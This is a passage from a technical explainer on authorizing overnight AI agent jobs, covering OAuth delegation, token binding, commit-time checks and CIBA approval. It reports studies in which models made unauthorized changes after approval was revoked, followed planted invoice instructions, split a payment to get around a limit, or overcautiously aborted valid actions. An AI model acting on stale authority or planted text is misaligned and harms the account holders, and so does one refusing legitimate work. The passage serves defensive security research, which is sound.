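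The company may not want the bank to see everything in an internal transaction token. DeCock (2026), in *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL*, describes a further draft in which the company's server reads the transaction token, removes internal details and puts the rest into the grant for the bank.

*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) covers a related case in which both applications trust the same login provider. The first application presents proof of the user's login, and the provider gives it a grant for the second. This suits an employee who is at work and logged in. Ganesan points out that the method depends on the user's login session and carries no evidence about the agent's key, and would add the agent's own credential as an actor token. Earlier versions of the draft discouraged actor tokens, but that language was removed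 in April (IETF, 2026).

By 02:00 Dana's proof of login may well have expired. *Identity Continuation Assertion for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (McGuinness, 2026) comes closest to addressing this problem. It describes a signed statement that carries a chain of delegation forward without the user having to log in again. The statement is short-lived, so the application can't prepare it at 17:00 and leave it in the queue. Some service has to issue it during the night, based on a record that Dana gave permission.

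### Binding a token to the worker

A sender-bound token works only for a party that can prove it holds a particular key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. Two published standards, DPoP and mutual TLS, provide this protection. With DPoP, the worker signs each request with its key. Mutual TLS ties the token to the certificate the worker uses for its encrypted connection.

The worker does not exist yet at 17:00, so the server can bind a token to it only after it starts and authenticates at 02:00. Ganesan's design, which nobody has yet fully built, follows this pattern when an agent moves from a laptop to the cloud. The cloud agent creates a new key, which lasts for one task, and receives its own narrower permission. The laptop's key never leaves the laptop.

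Binding a token to a worker is only as strong as the check on the worker's identity. Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker, a program that issues and checks bound tokens, and tested it with stolen tokens. The attacks failed unless the attacker could also present the victim's workload identity, the credential a running program uses to prove what it is. In Dana's case, binding the token to the invoice worker's key gives little protection if any process on a shared machine can obtain that key.

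| Mechanism | Status | What it leaves open for delayed work |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange, by Jones and colleagues | Published standard | What represents a user whose token has expired |
| Transaction tokens, by Tulshibagwale and colleagues | Working-group draft 11, awaiting its write-up in August 2026 | Which absent users a scheduled worker may act for |
| Identity chaining, by Schwenkschuster and colleagues | Approved, and in the RFC Editor's queue in August 2026 | How the worker gets a valid token at home before it contacts the other organization |
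| Identity assertion grant, by Parecki and colleagues | Working-group draft 04, May 2026 | What to do once the user's proof of login has expired |
| Continuation assertion, by McGuinness | Individual draft, June 2026 | Services without a shared login provider, which are not its main use |
| Verifiable actor chains, by Prasad and colleagues | Individual draft, June 2026 | Whether the user still has the right, since the chain records only who acted |
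| DPoP and mutual TLS | Published standards | How to bind a token to a worker that has not started |

### Narrowing authority at each hand-off

When the worker passes part of the job to a sub-agent, the sub-agent should receive no more authority than its part requires. Write C₀ for the authority Dana gave the job, C₁ for the worker's and C₂ for the sub-agent's. The rule is

C₂ ⊆ C₁ ⊆ C₀.

A sub-agent that matches invoices would get permission to read and match them, but not to pay them. If it starts another sub-agent, that one can't pay them either, because permission removed at one step can't be restored at a later one.

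The rule does not limit totals, which was also the problem with the two purchasing agents described earlier. If Dana's grant allows a total of $60,000 in payments and the worker gives each of four sub-agents the same limit, together they could pay out $240,000. The worker has to divide the budget among them, or the payment service has to keep one running total for the task.

South describes two ways to narrow a token's permissions. With token exchange, the worker requests a narrower token from the authorization server. This keeps policy in one place and makes tokens easier to revoke, but adds a delay at each hand-off. With formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits, the holder adds restrictions to its own token without contacting the server, and nobody can remove them afterwards. This works even when the server is down, but makes it harder to revoke tokens that the worker has already passed on.

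Token exchange does not guarantee a narrower token, because what the new token allows depends on the server's policy. Dantuluri and Sundi therefore had their broker reject any exchange that would widen a token's permissions. They simulated 2,000 hand-offs in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could perform all 8,100 if it had received the original broad token, but an average of only 1.5 if the broker had narrowed the token. The size of this gap depends mostly on how many actions they included in the environment. More usefully, they found that the number of actions a narrowed token allowed depended only on the sub-agent's task, so it would not grow as the company added systems.

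### DelegateGuard

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, tested narrowing in more detail. DelegateGuard is a reference monitor, a program that every action must pass through before it takes effect. It works from grants of the form

G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩,

where h is the agent that holds the grant, p the purpose, L the labels of data the agent may move, O the permitted operations and S the permitted destinations. The number d limits further delegation, and r records whether someone has revoked the grant. The monitor allows an action only if it comes from the holder, fits the purpose, and uses permitted data, operations and destinations. Every grant from which this one descends must also still be active. That last condition matters for queued work, since a worker may wake up after someone has canceled the parent task. The prototype has no expiry time, which an overnight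 system would need to add.

The researchers built 45 attacks on five office tasks, such as sorting email and reviewing code. DelegateGuard blocked all 45 and allowed all 45 matching legitimate actions. This confirms only that DelegateGuard follows its rules, because every attack attempted something the grant plainly excluded. When the researchers gave planted instructions to two small open models, one proposed the attacker's action in 42 of the 45 cases and the other in 44. Newer models might do so less often, but DelegateGuard's decisions do not depend on whether the model resists.

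A harder test used 26 attacks, many of which stayed within the authority the agent already had.

| Defense | Leaks in 26 attacks | Legitimate actions blocked, of 5 | Canceled-task and wrong-data actions allowed, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 | 10 |
| Fixed list of permitted destinations | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Filter that looks for the secret in outgoing content | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 | 0 |

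DelegateGuard did no better than a fixed list on leaks, but it blocked ten other actions that the fixed list allowed. In five of these cases, the worker tried to finish a canceled task, and in the other five it tried to send the wrong data to a permitted destination. The researchers designed all ten cases themselves, so the results cannot show how often this advantage would matter in practice, but continuing after cancellation is a kind of failure that background jobs produce.

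The initial grant matters at least as much as the monitor. When the researchers added one external address to the grant for convenience, 30 of the original 45 attacks succeeded. DelegateGuard still blocked the other 15, which relied on revoked grants.

The three leaks in the harder test all came from code review, where the agent's job was to post comments that outsiders could read. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a monitor of this type cannot prevent such leaks. Suppose the monitor considers the holder, purpose, data labels, operation, destination and chain of grants, but ignores the content and quantity of what the agent sends. Take any destination that is both permitted and visible to outsiders. The proof has three steps:

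1. Since the destination is permitted, the monitor allows some harmless message to it.
2. Replace the harmless content with a secret, and leave everything the monitor considers unchanged.
3. The monitor has the same information as before, so it gives the same answer. The message goes out, and an outsider reads it.

In Dana's job, the visible destination could be the note sent with each payment. Suppliers are supposed to read the note, so a compromised worker could make an otherwise correct payment and include another supplier's prices in the note.

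The proof is short because the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that the monitor ignores content. The proof also assumes that the worker has the secret, which suggests denying a worker that writes payment notes access to other suppliers' contracts. Another remedy is to have ordinary code write each note from the invoice number, so that the model writes no free text. Filtering the content is the general solution, but the simple filter in the experiment blocked four of the five legitimate actions.

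### Possession and continuity

A worker can use the wrong token for a payment even when that token is narrowly scoped, current and bound to that worker. The worker that handles invoices for both Dana and Luis holds a token for each. It could use Luis's token, with its higher limit, to pay Dana's $1,500 invoice, which reached the payment list by mistake. Sender binding does not prevent this, because the worker rightfully holds both tokens.

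Gallo argues that no check based on possession alone can catch this. Describe each use of authority as (o, r, ℓ), where o is the operation, r the resource and ℓ the lineage, meaning the chain of steps that leads back to the original request. A check based on possession considers o and r but ignores ℓ. For any two lineages ℓ and ℓ′, its answer A therefore satisfies

A(o, r, ℓ) = A(o, r, ℓ′).

A $1,500 payment for Luis's own invoice and a $1,500 payment for Dana's invoice can involve the same operation, company account and token, and differ only in their lineage. A check that ignores lineage must allow both or refuse both, so it will make the wrong decision on one of them.

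Gallo's alternative, Proof-of-Continuity, requires each step to prove that it follows from the previous step, and to carry no more authority than that step had. A $1,500 payment for Dana's invoice would have to follow from Dana's request, which never covered that amount, so the service would refuse it even though the worker also holds Luis's token.

The mathematics is sound, but it shows only that a check cannot distinguish cases that differ only in information it doesn't use. Whether the argument matters in practice depends on how many real checks use no lineage information at all. Gallo counts ordinary precautions such as single-use numbers, timestamps and limits on where a token works as evidence of lineage. By that standard, the queue message for Dana's job already contains some of this evidence. If the server copies the task ID into the worker's token, and the payment service confirms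 that the invoice belongs to that task's batch, the service will refuse to pay Dana's invoice with Luis's token. Gallo leaves open how to construct the proof that links one step to the next, but a company can add this check without waiting for a new protocol.

Continuity also doesn't prevent other failures in Dana's job. Every payment at 02:00 continues her request from 17:00, so the chain is unbroken even though the authority is stale. The planted request for $460 can also pass unless her grant covers only matched invoices and known accounts.

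Under Gallo's model, implementers must also decide how to distinguish a worker's own housekeeping from actions that a user caused. The model covers only a single sequence of steps, but a job with four sub-agents branches and then merges.

Gallo proves that a system can't combine three properties: checks that ignore lineage, workers that hold other authority alongside the user's, and safety from confused deputies. Gallo would give up the first because services generally need their own rights. For an invoice worker, giving up most of the second may be easier. The company can remove payment rights from the worker's own account and run Dana's and Luis's invoices in separate processes, each with access to only one person's token. Neither process could then pay Dana's invoice with Luis's authority, even if the payment service checks only the token.

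## Checking authority again when the job acts

Running Dana's and Luis's invoices in separate processes stops the worker from paying one person's invoices with the other's rights, but it doesn't stop the worker from using rights that Dana has lost. To prevent that, the system has to check her authority again after 17:00, and the designer has to decide when.

### Four places to check

The system can check authority when the application queues the job, when the worker starts, before each tool call, or at the commit, while the payment service can still withhold the payment. The table shows which problems each check could catch. Each row changes only one thing about the evening Dana planned.

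| What happens | Queueing, 17:00 | Job start, 02:00 | Before each tool call | Commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana loses her payment rights at 18:30 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Someone edits a supplier's bank details at 22:00 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| A finance manager withdraws the grant at 02:40 | no | no | yes, from then on | yes, from then on |
| The manager withdraws the grant after the worker's check but before the payment service pays | no | no | no | yes |
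| Planted text requests a payment that the grant allows | no | no | no | no |

One check at 02:00 would catch the loss of Dana's rights, so it is an easy improvement for a company that now checks only at 17:00. But the job runs for two hours after that check. If the rights were instead revoked at 02:40, when the worker had handled about 133 invoices, a system that checked only at the start would let it continue through the other 267. Checking before each tool call reduces the time in which a revocation can go unnoticed to the seconds between the check and the payment, and only a check at the commit eliminates it.

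The commit can happen later than the tool call. If the payment service collects instructions overnight and releases them to the bank at 06:00, the commit happens at 06:00, and a check at 02:26 is still too early. *Beyond Policy Engines* (2026) points out that verification, release and external effect may all happen at different times, and that a cryptographic fingerprint of the request cannot by itself account for a revocation in between.

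Failing to recheck authority before acting on it is an old problem in computer security. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists "checked once, trusted forever" among the recurring root causes of flaws in coding agents.

*Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) compared early and late checks on 10,302 actions that agents had proposed in AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether planted instructions divert agents from their tasks. After the system approved an action, a separate program sometimes changed its circumstances, for example by revoking the authorization or altering the target. This left 4,403 actions invalid and 5,899 valid.

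In one test, a system that checked only at approval carried out all 4,403 invalid actions. Checking again at commit let through 61% of them when the check compared only the action with the approved one, and 39% when it compared only the authorization and related records. A check that compared all of these let none through. All four versions carried out every valid action. The test used fixed program logic and changes made for the test, so it shows which comparisons a check needs but doesn't measure how often authority changes in practice.

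Earlier checks are still useful. A refusal at 17:00 reaches Dana while she can do something about it, and a refusal at 02:00 prevents two hours of pointless payment attempts. But every payment should always go through the last check, even if the job passed the earlier ones.

### Five conditions at the commit

A check at the commit needs a rule for what counts as sufficient authority. Santos-Grueiro proposes one called commit-time authorization, under which the service may act only if at least one complete, current justification covers the exact effect. A justification has up to five parts. For the payment of invoice 87, they could be:

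| Part | What has to be true | Who confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | An approval that covers this exact payment is still in force | The service that stores approvals |
| Premises | The facts behind the approval still hold: Dana may make payments, and the supplier's bank details have not changed | The staff directory and the supplier database |
| Dependencies | The earlier steps have finished, including matching the invoice to an order | The job scheduler |
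| Binding | The payee, amount and invoice in the request are the ones approved | The payment service |
| Eligibility | Nobody has canceled or replaced this run of the job | The job scheduler |

The premises matter most in Dana's timeline, where her grant may still be in force at 02:00 because nobody withdrew it when she changed role. The check then refuses the payments only if the policy lists her right to pay as a premise.

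Write a justification as J = (g, P, O, b, e), for its grant, premises, dependencies, binding and eligibility. Let c be the exact effect, including its target, operation and a fingerprint of its contents, and let x be the state of the relevant records together with c. A justification is valid when

Valid(x, J) = Shape(J) ∧ Trusted(J) ∧ Coherent(J) ∧ Live(g, c) ∧ Current(P) ∧ Ready(O) ∧ Bound(b, c) ∧ Eligible(e).

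The last five terms are the conditions in the table. The first three concern the evidence itself:

- *Shape* requires every piece of evidence that the policy lists, exactly once.
- *Trusted* requires each piece to come from the party responsible for that kind of fact. The supplier database can confirm bank details but cannot grant approvals.
- *Coherent* requires every piece to belong to the same justification.

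If S is the set of justifications submitted with the payment, the service may pay when

∃J ∈ S : Valid(x, J).

An action needs only one valid justification. If the head of accounts separately approved the same payment at 19:00, that approval lets the payment go ahead at 02:00, even though Dana's justification fails because she has lost her rights. A policy can omit premises, dependencies or eligibility where they are irrelevant, but it must always require a grant and a binding.

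The agent can also change overnight. An operator might move the worker to a new model at 23:00 or add a tool that sends email, although Dana approved the agent before either change. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proposes that each grant list the changes under which it stays valid. Any other change would suspend the grant, even if the next action is small.

They also give each grant a fixed ceiling B, so that the authority in use at time t is

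P(t) = P_proposed(t) ∩ B.

The agent may give up authority freely and regain it with suitable evidence, but good performance never raises the maximum authority it can hold. Moving to a new phase of a task also counts as a change. In Dana's job, the move from matching invoices to paying them is a natural place to check the grant, because the consequences change even though the agent does not. The paper contains a model and proofs but no experiments. A designer could apply the idea within commit-time authorization by making the agent's approved configuration a premise.

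### Why the service must not combine approvals

The requirement that all the evidence belong to one justification may look like a formality. Santos-Grueiro uses a support ticket to show why it matters:

1. A reviewer gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7.
2. Someone edits the ticket, which becomes version 8.
3. A reviewer gives approval 4 for version 8.
4. The reviewer revokes approval 4. Approval 3 remains in force.
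5. The agent tries to make the approved change to version 8.

| Evidence | Approval in force? | Version approved | Current version | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | yes | 7 | 8 | refuse, because the ticket has changed |
| Approval 4 | no | 8 | 8 | refuse, because the reviewer revoked it |
| Approval 3's grant with approval 4's version | yes | 8 | 8 | refuse, because nobody now approves a change to version 8 |

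A service that checks each condition separately would wrongly accept the last row, because it would find a genuine approval in force and genuine evidence that matches the current version. The correct rule requires a single justification that meets every condition (∃J ∀ condition), but the separate checks allow different justifications to meet different conditions (∀ condition ∃J).

The same mistake could cost Dana's company money. Suppose Dana approves a payment to a supplier, and then someone changes the bank account listed for the supplier. The head of accounts approves a payment to the new account, then suspects fraud and withdraws the approval. A faulty service could combine Dana's approval, which is still in force, with the evidence for the new account and pay the suspected fraudster.

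To prevent this, each party that supplies evidence signs it together with the identifier of the justification it belongs to. Santos-Grueiro used the proof checker Lean to prove that, with this rule, an accepted change always has a live approval given for the current version. The proof depends on honest record-keeping. If the approval service reuses an identifier, or records approval 3 as covering version 8, the check can accept a change that nobody approved. So far, combined approvals have appeared only in constructed tests. In one test, removing the rule from a LangChain add-on let the change through.

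### Making the check and the payment one step

A check at the commit works only if nothing can change between the check and the effect. Databases ensure this with transactions and locks, which make several operations succeed or fail as one. The payment service would look up the grant, test the conditions and record the payment in a single transaction. If a revocation takes effect before the transaction, the service refuses the payment. If it takes effect afterward, the payment has already gone through.

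Santos-Grueiro built a program called CommitGate that collects the signed evidence and picks a complete justification before the request reaches the service. Its decision is only provisional, and the service has to confirm it in the same transaction as the effect. In tests on three small systems, each defense faced 12 authorized and 12 unauthorized actions:

| Defense | Unauthorized actions carried out, of 12 | Authorized actions carried out, of 12 |
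|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 12 |
| A second look at the resource before acting | 9 | 12 |
| The full check inside the service's transaction | 0 | 12 |
| CommitGate, followed by that same check | 0 | 12 |

The last two rows are equally safe, so a company whose payment service can do the whole check does not need CommitGate. The separate program helps when several services have different policies, since they can share its code, and it can report which piece of evidence was missing.

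The system also needs to check file edits again when it applies them. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, tested conflicting edits in one live run of a coding agent. One session read a file and queued a change for approval, and a second session then changed the file with its own approval. When the system released the first session's change, it confirmed the user, path, operation and permission version but not the file's version, and it overwrote the newer work.

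In 300 controlled cases, comparing file versions blocked all 160 outdated changes and allowed all 140 valid ones. Zhang and colleagues considered time limits on approvals as an alternative. A short limit rejects changes that a person reviewed slowly, and a long one misses rapid edits. A time limit would suit Dana's job particularly badly because she wants the approval to last eleven hours, and a supplier's bank details can change in a minute.

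Some conflicts involve a shared limit instead of a shared record. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives an example in which a team has spent nine credits of its ten-credit daily budget, and two agents each try to transfer one credit from different accounts. Both checks find one credit left, so both pass, and the team brings its total to eleven. The database reports no conflict because the transfers touch different accounts.

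Dana's four sub-agents could do the same. If their payments total $59,700 against a $60,000 limit, two of them can each check that a $200 payment fits before either payment is added, and together take the total to $60,100. The service therefore has to test the running total and add the payment to it in one step. Peng and Wu require the result to match what would have happened if the actions had run one at a time, each checked immediately beforehand. Locking the whole system would achieve this but would hold up unrelated work, so their prototype protects only the records that a given rule depends on.

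### When approvals and payments belong to different services

A transaction in the payment service's database cannot lock a grant in another service's database. The payment service could query the approval service to check whether Dana's grant is in force, but the result may be out of date by the time the payment goes through.

Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, which is a short-lived permission for one specific effect. For invoice 87 it would work like this:

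1. The worker prepares the payment and asks the approval service for a reservation.
2. The approval service checks the justification and issues a reservation with the exact payment, the version of the supplier record, an expiry time and a number that nobody has used before.
3. The worker sends the reservation to the payment service with its request.
4. In one transaction, the payment service confirms that the reservation matches the request and has not expired, confirms the supplier record's version, marks the number as used and records the payment.

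The payment service refuses any second use of the same number. The reservation also limits how old the approval can be. If a reservation lasts τ and each service's clock is within ε of the true time, the payment service can accept it no later than

τ + 2ε

after the approval service issued it. The clock error counts twice because the two clocks can be wrong in opposite directions. Take a lifetime of 30 seconds and a clock error of up to two seconds. The approval service issues a reservation at exactly 02:26:00, but its clock is two seconds fast and shows 02:26:02, so it sets the expiry at 02:26:32. The payment service's clock is two seconds slow and reaches 02:26:32 when the true time is 02:26:34. The payment service can therefore accept the reservation for 34 seconds.

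If a manager withdraws the grant one second after the approval service issues the reservation, the payment can still go through during the remaining 33 seconds. A company that needs revocation to work immediately has to let the approval service cancel reservations, or have both services commit together.

Santos-Grueiro tested this arrangement with five language models in 300 runs. A model prepared a change to a ticket, after which the test could withdraw the approval while leaving the ticket at version 7. Checking only the ticket's version allowed every change whose approval had been withdrawn. Rereading both services caught approvals withdrawn before the reread but not those withdrawn just after it. The reservation system refused the change in both cases. In all these runs, the approval was withdrawn before the approval service issued the reservation. In a simulation where the approval was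 withdrawn while the reservation was active, the reservation stayed usable until it expired, as the formula predicts.

Shorter reservation lifetimes reduce the risk but can block valid work. In a test on one cloud machine, with 16 workers changing separate records, 95.5% of changes finished within a 100-millisecond lifetime and 99.95% within 300 milliseconds. When all 16 tried to change the same record, only one succeeded each time, even with a longer lifetime, because its change created a new version and invalidated the other 15 reservations.

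That result affects how a designer should set the premises for Dana's job. Suppose every payment updates a "last paid" date in the supplier's record. If each reservation depends on the version of the whole record, sub-agents paying the same supplier will keep blocking one another. Making the reservation depend only on the bank details avoids this.

The worker also needs a rule for when the payment service's reply gets lost, which a reservation alone does not provide. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) describes a system that keeps the original reservation open until it has confirmed the outcome. The system allows a replacement only after confirming that the first request had no effect and blocking any late delivery of it. In trials with the payment company Stripe and the email service Resend, there were no duplicates across 40 replacements, 30 overlapping confirmations and cancellations,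 and ten crash recoveries at Stripe. This protection would prevent the worker from paying invoice 87 twice after a timeout.

AID-Guard also checks authority several times before a request reaches the provider, and the request must pass each check. A revocation recorded before the final submission stops the request, while one recorded afterwards blocks further requests but does not recall the one already sent.

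### What models do when authority changes

Santos-Grueiro tested whether capable models notice when their authority is gone, an ability that might seem to make these checks unnecessary. The five models tested were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

The main study used 18 tasks, each ending in a lasting change such as an update to a record. The instructions permitted the change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. After the agent first tried to prepare or write the change, the test withdrew the approval or altered something it depended on. In some runs the agent received no signal. In others it received a factual notice with the result of its preparation step, or had a tool for looking up the current status. With two kinds of change per task, each model had 36 runs under each arrangement. The table gives the number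 of runs in which the agent completed the task through an unauthorized change when the service had no protection.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Fable | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Sonnet | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's cybersecurity misuse filter blocked many of the requests. The requests Fable answered may not be typical of the full set, so its figures are harder to compare with the others.

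In 22 of the 36 changes, the agent could not have discovered the change with its ordinary tools, so a better model would have done no better unless it had stopped for some other reason. In the other 14, rereading the record would have shown the change, but the models often did not reread it. GPT completed the job without authority in 8 of these cases, Sonnet in 9 and Gemma in 13.

GPT used the status tool most and gained the most from it. It checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and its unauthorized completions fell from 25 to 2. Sonnet checked in 12 runs, and its total fell from 30 to 22. Qwen never checked, and its total stayed at 26. Notices worked better than the tool, but they have to arrive in time. In 12 of its 15 failures with a notice, Qwen had sent the final change together with the preparation step, before any notice could reach it. For Dana's job, it would be worth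 having the company's staff system notify the worker at 18:30 or as soon as the worker starts, but a notice cannot replace the check at the payment service.

The 18 tasks are invented, and every run shown in the table includes a change, so the figures do not estimate how often real agents act without authority.

In a simpler experiment, the models were clearly told whether the evidence was still valid and only had to choose between committing and aborting. Qwen committed in 207 of the 215 cases marked invalid. The other models rarely committed in invalid cases, but they also aborted many valid ones, which would leave legitimate invoices unpaid. GPT aborted all 54 valid cases, giving the need for another check as its reason, although the experiment offered no way to make one. Sonnet aborted 32 of the 54.

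#### Tasks scored as successful

Three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, an established benchmark for tool-using agents, show how easily ordinary scoring misses the problem. The agent had to change an address, process a return and cancel an order. Santos-Grueiro added a permission that the account holder could revoke, then revoked it just before the agent's first change.

Without protection, Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet each made the unauthorized change in all three tasks, and the benchmark's official scorer gave them full credit. Qwen did so once. The scorer compares only the final database with the expected one, and the database doesn't record whether the agent still had permission. Every model that saw a notice of the revocation withheld the change.

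Coding tasks had the same gap. Using the agent software OpenHands, the models fixed two old bugs in Requests, a widely used Python library, and then published their work. After the agent had read the approval, the release service revoked permission to publish to production, the live version of the software. When the service checked only that the code was the expected version, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to production in all 12 runs, with code that passed every test.

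When the service also checked the permission, it blocked all 12 and still allowed the 12 production releases in runs where nobody had revoked anything. After a silent revocation, these models published to a separately approved staging area in 11 runs and stopped in the remaining one. They found this alternative because the instructions described it. Dana's job could have a similar instruction to leave matched invoices for someone with payment rights when the service refuses a payment. Qwen and Gemma usually failed before the publishing step, so their results are weak evidence of how they respond to a refusal.

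LangChain gives the model even less opportunity to react. Its approval feature pauses the agent while a person decides, then runs the approved call as soon as the person agrees. In 23 runs, something happened during the pause that invalidated the approval. LangChain still carried out all 28 affected changes because the model had no turn to reconsider. With CommitGate added, the system refused all 28. The four models other than Qwen reread the records after every refusal and went on to make 19 authorized changes and no unauthorized ones.

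Some refusals in the LangChain tests were unnecessary. The policy tied each approval to the version of the whole ticket, so a change to a field the agent had never read invalidated the approval. This caused four refusals for Qwen and three for each of the other models.

### Cost and assumptions

CommitGate added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the admission step on average, compared with a simpler program that made the same decision. The complete process, including the reservation, took about 47 to 57 milliseconds, so 400 payments made one after another would take up at most 23 seconds of a two-hour job. These measurements come from small test services on a desktop computer and on cloud machines in the same location. A payment service in another region, or one under heavy load, would take longer.

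The safety guarantee depends more on how the company sets up the system than on the system's speed. Every payment has to pass through the check, the policy has to include every fact that matters, and the parties that supply evidence have to be honest. If the worker can also pay through an old interface that bypasses the check, the guarantee doesn't cover those payments. When Santos-Grueiro fed the system false reports that all the evidence was current, it let the unauthorized actions through.

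It is hard to make the check cover every fact an attack might alter. Shu tested the same commit-time check on attacks designed by other researchers. Excluding replays, 1,200 of the attacks altered a fact the check covered, and it blocked all of them. It also handled replays correctly in a separate test of 160. But across the full set of 2,560 attacks, 25% of the harmful actions went through, because many attacks altered facts the check didn't cover, such as where a value had come from.

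A reimplementation that Shu labels "CommitGuard-faithful" let through 44.5%. Santos-Grueiro objects that this version of commit-time authorization used a different policy and final service, so the figure is weak evidence about CommitGate itself. It is better evidence that results depend heavily on which facts the policy lists.

The attacks came from *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026), and Zheng and Yang's own system blocked all of them. The two, who founded the security company ZAST.AI, describe the results as a test of whether the system follows its rules, not an estimate of real attacks.

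Zheng and Yang also give an example of a fact that is easy to leave out. A gateway approves a payment to "merchant 9", and another program looks up the merchant's bank account. If compromised, that program can substitute an attacker's account and sign the request. The signature is genuine, and the agent has permission to use the payment tool. If the system issues its final permission after the substitution, the permission will match the attacker's account. They therefore require separate evidence from a trusted directory that the account belongs to merchant 9.

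### Planted text within a valid grant

A check at the commit can enforce only the limits in the grant and the policy. If Dana keeps her payment rights and her grant allows any payment under $500, the $460 payment requested in the text of invoice 212 still passes. Zhang and Zhang note about their own proof that keeping an action within its authorized limit doesn't establish that it serves the user's intent.

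In 2,847 AgentDojo runs with planted instructions, Shu found that the attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time both with and without the commit-time check. The check blocked no actions because nothing had changed between the agent's decision and its action.

A grant limited to matched invoices and known bank accounts would stop that payment, but only if the planted text cannot influence the evidence of a match. If the payment service accepts the model's report that it has matched invoice 212, the text only has to get the model to report a match. Ordinary program code should compare the invoice with the purchase order and confirm the match to the service.

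## Getting approval from a user who is away

The program that compares invoices with purchase orders will also find genuine invoices that Dana's grant does not cover. Invoice 305 matches its order, but it is for $1,840, and Dana limited the job to invoices under $500. The invoice is due on 4 December, a few hours after the job runs. The worker reaches it at about 03:31, when Dana is asleep.

Suppose in this section that Dana keeps her payment rights overnight and may approve payments of up to $2,000 herself, so the $500 limit applies only to the job. Otherwise asking her would be pointless, because she cannot approve a payment she has no right to make.

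### When a job needs a new decision

A background job needs a new decision from a person in four situations:

- The action is outside the grant, as with invoice 305.
- The grant has expired. Dana's ends at 04:30, so a job that stalls until 05:00 has to ask again.
- The target has changed, for example because someone edited a supplier's bank details at 22:00.
- The task itself has changed in a way that matters.

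A changed task is the hardest to recognize, because the agent's goal may stay the same. Soto (2026) warns in *When One Task Becomes Another* that an agent can pursue a legitimate goal through workarounds that exceed its authority. Suppose the payment service rejects a $1,840 payment for invoice 305, and the worker splits it into four payments of $460. Each payment is under $500 and goes to the right supplier, but together they get around Dana's limit.

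Soto proposes that a system outside the agent reauthorize the work at every material transition between tasks. Soto also argues that failures of task lineage and failures to identify scope need different controls. In the split payment, for example, a check on lineage would pass all four payments because they trace back to Dana's request, but a check on the total paid for each invoice would catch them.

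The designer still has to define "material". If every step counted as material, Dana would receive hundreds of requests. Better triggers are events that ordinary code can detect, such as a new payee, a second payment for one invoice or an operation missing from the grant. Moving from matching to paying needs no new request, because Dana approved both at 17:00.

### From the worker's request to Dana's phone

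Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) is an OpenID standard for asking a user who is not at the application's screen. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, describe an exchange that would work like this for invoice 305:

1. At 03:31 the worker's application authenticates to the authorization server and sends a request. It includes the permissions the application wants and exactly one hint that identifies Dana. It can also include a short binding message and a preferred expiry time.
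2. The server validates the request and immediately returns a request ID and the number of seconds until it expires. The worker moves on to invoice 306.
3. The server notifies Dana's phone, authenticates her and shows her the request.
4. Dana sees it at 07:12 and approves or refuses.
5. The application collects the result. If she approved, it receives an access token, and the request ID cannot be used again.

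The hint can be the signed proof of Dana's 17:00 login, even if it has expired, because the server uses it only to find out whom to ask.

In the standard's sample response, the approval request expires after 120 seconds. That is long enough for a customer at a shop counter, but too short for a request sent to Dana at 03:31. To give her until 09:00, the application would have to ask for 19,740 seconds, and the server may choose a shorter time. By 07:12 the worker has exited and the original grant has expired, so Dana's approval has to create a new grant for this one payment, and a new worker has to make the payment.

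The application can learn the result in three ways:

- In poll mode, it keeps asking the server. At the default minimum interval of five seconds, it could send almost 4,000 requests by 09:00, although a server can reduce this by holding each request open for up to 30 seconds.
- In ping mode, the server notifies the application that a result is ready, and the application then authenticates and collects the token.
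- In push mode, the server sends the token itself to an address the application registered earlier.

South recommends polling for batch work, but ping mode suits a wait of several hours better. In ping mode, the server doesn't have to notify the application when a request expires, so the application needs its own timer or it could wait forever. The OpenID Foundation's *Financial-grade API*, a draft profile of CIBA for high-risk uses such as payments, prohibits push mode, partly because the application can receive the token without authenticating.

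The binding message also works better in a shop than for an overnight job. In a shop, the payment terminal and the customer's phone show the same code, and the customer compares them. At 07:12, Dana has no second screen to compare with her phone. The application could show her a job number at 17:00 and repeat it on her phone, but she would have to remember it. South suggests using the message to give the user rich context, while Fernandez and colleagues recommend keeping it short and plain. The payment details therefore belong elsewhere. Auth0's *Asynchronous Authorization* puts them in a Rich Authorization Request, an OAuth extension for structured details, so the phone can display a specific amount and payee.

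An attacker who knows Dana's phone number might also be able to trigger requests. CIBA offers an optional defense, a secret code that the user gives the application each time. The application must not store the code, so an overnight job cannot supply it. The OpenID Foundation's profile instead recommends single-use identifiers and requires the application to sign its requests so that the server can keep them for an audit.

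### Approving a set of actions in advance

Dana's 17:00 grant is already an approval in advance. The two methods work well together because they fail in different ways.

| | Approval in advance | Request during the job |
|---|---|---|
| When Dana decides | At 17:00, while setting up the task | When she next looks at her phone |
| What she knows | The kinds of payment and their limits | The exact payment and what the job found |
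| Delay | None | Possibly until morning |
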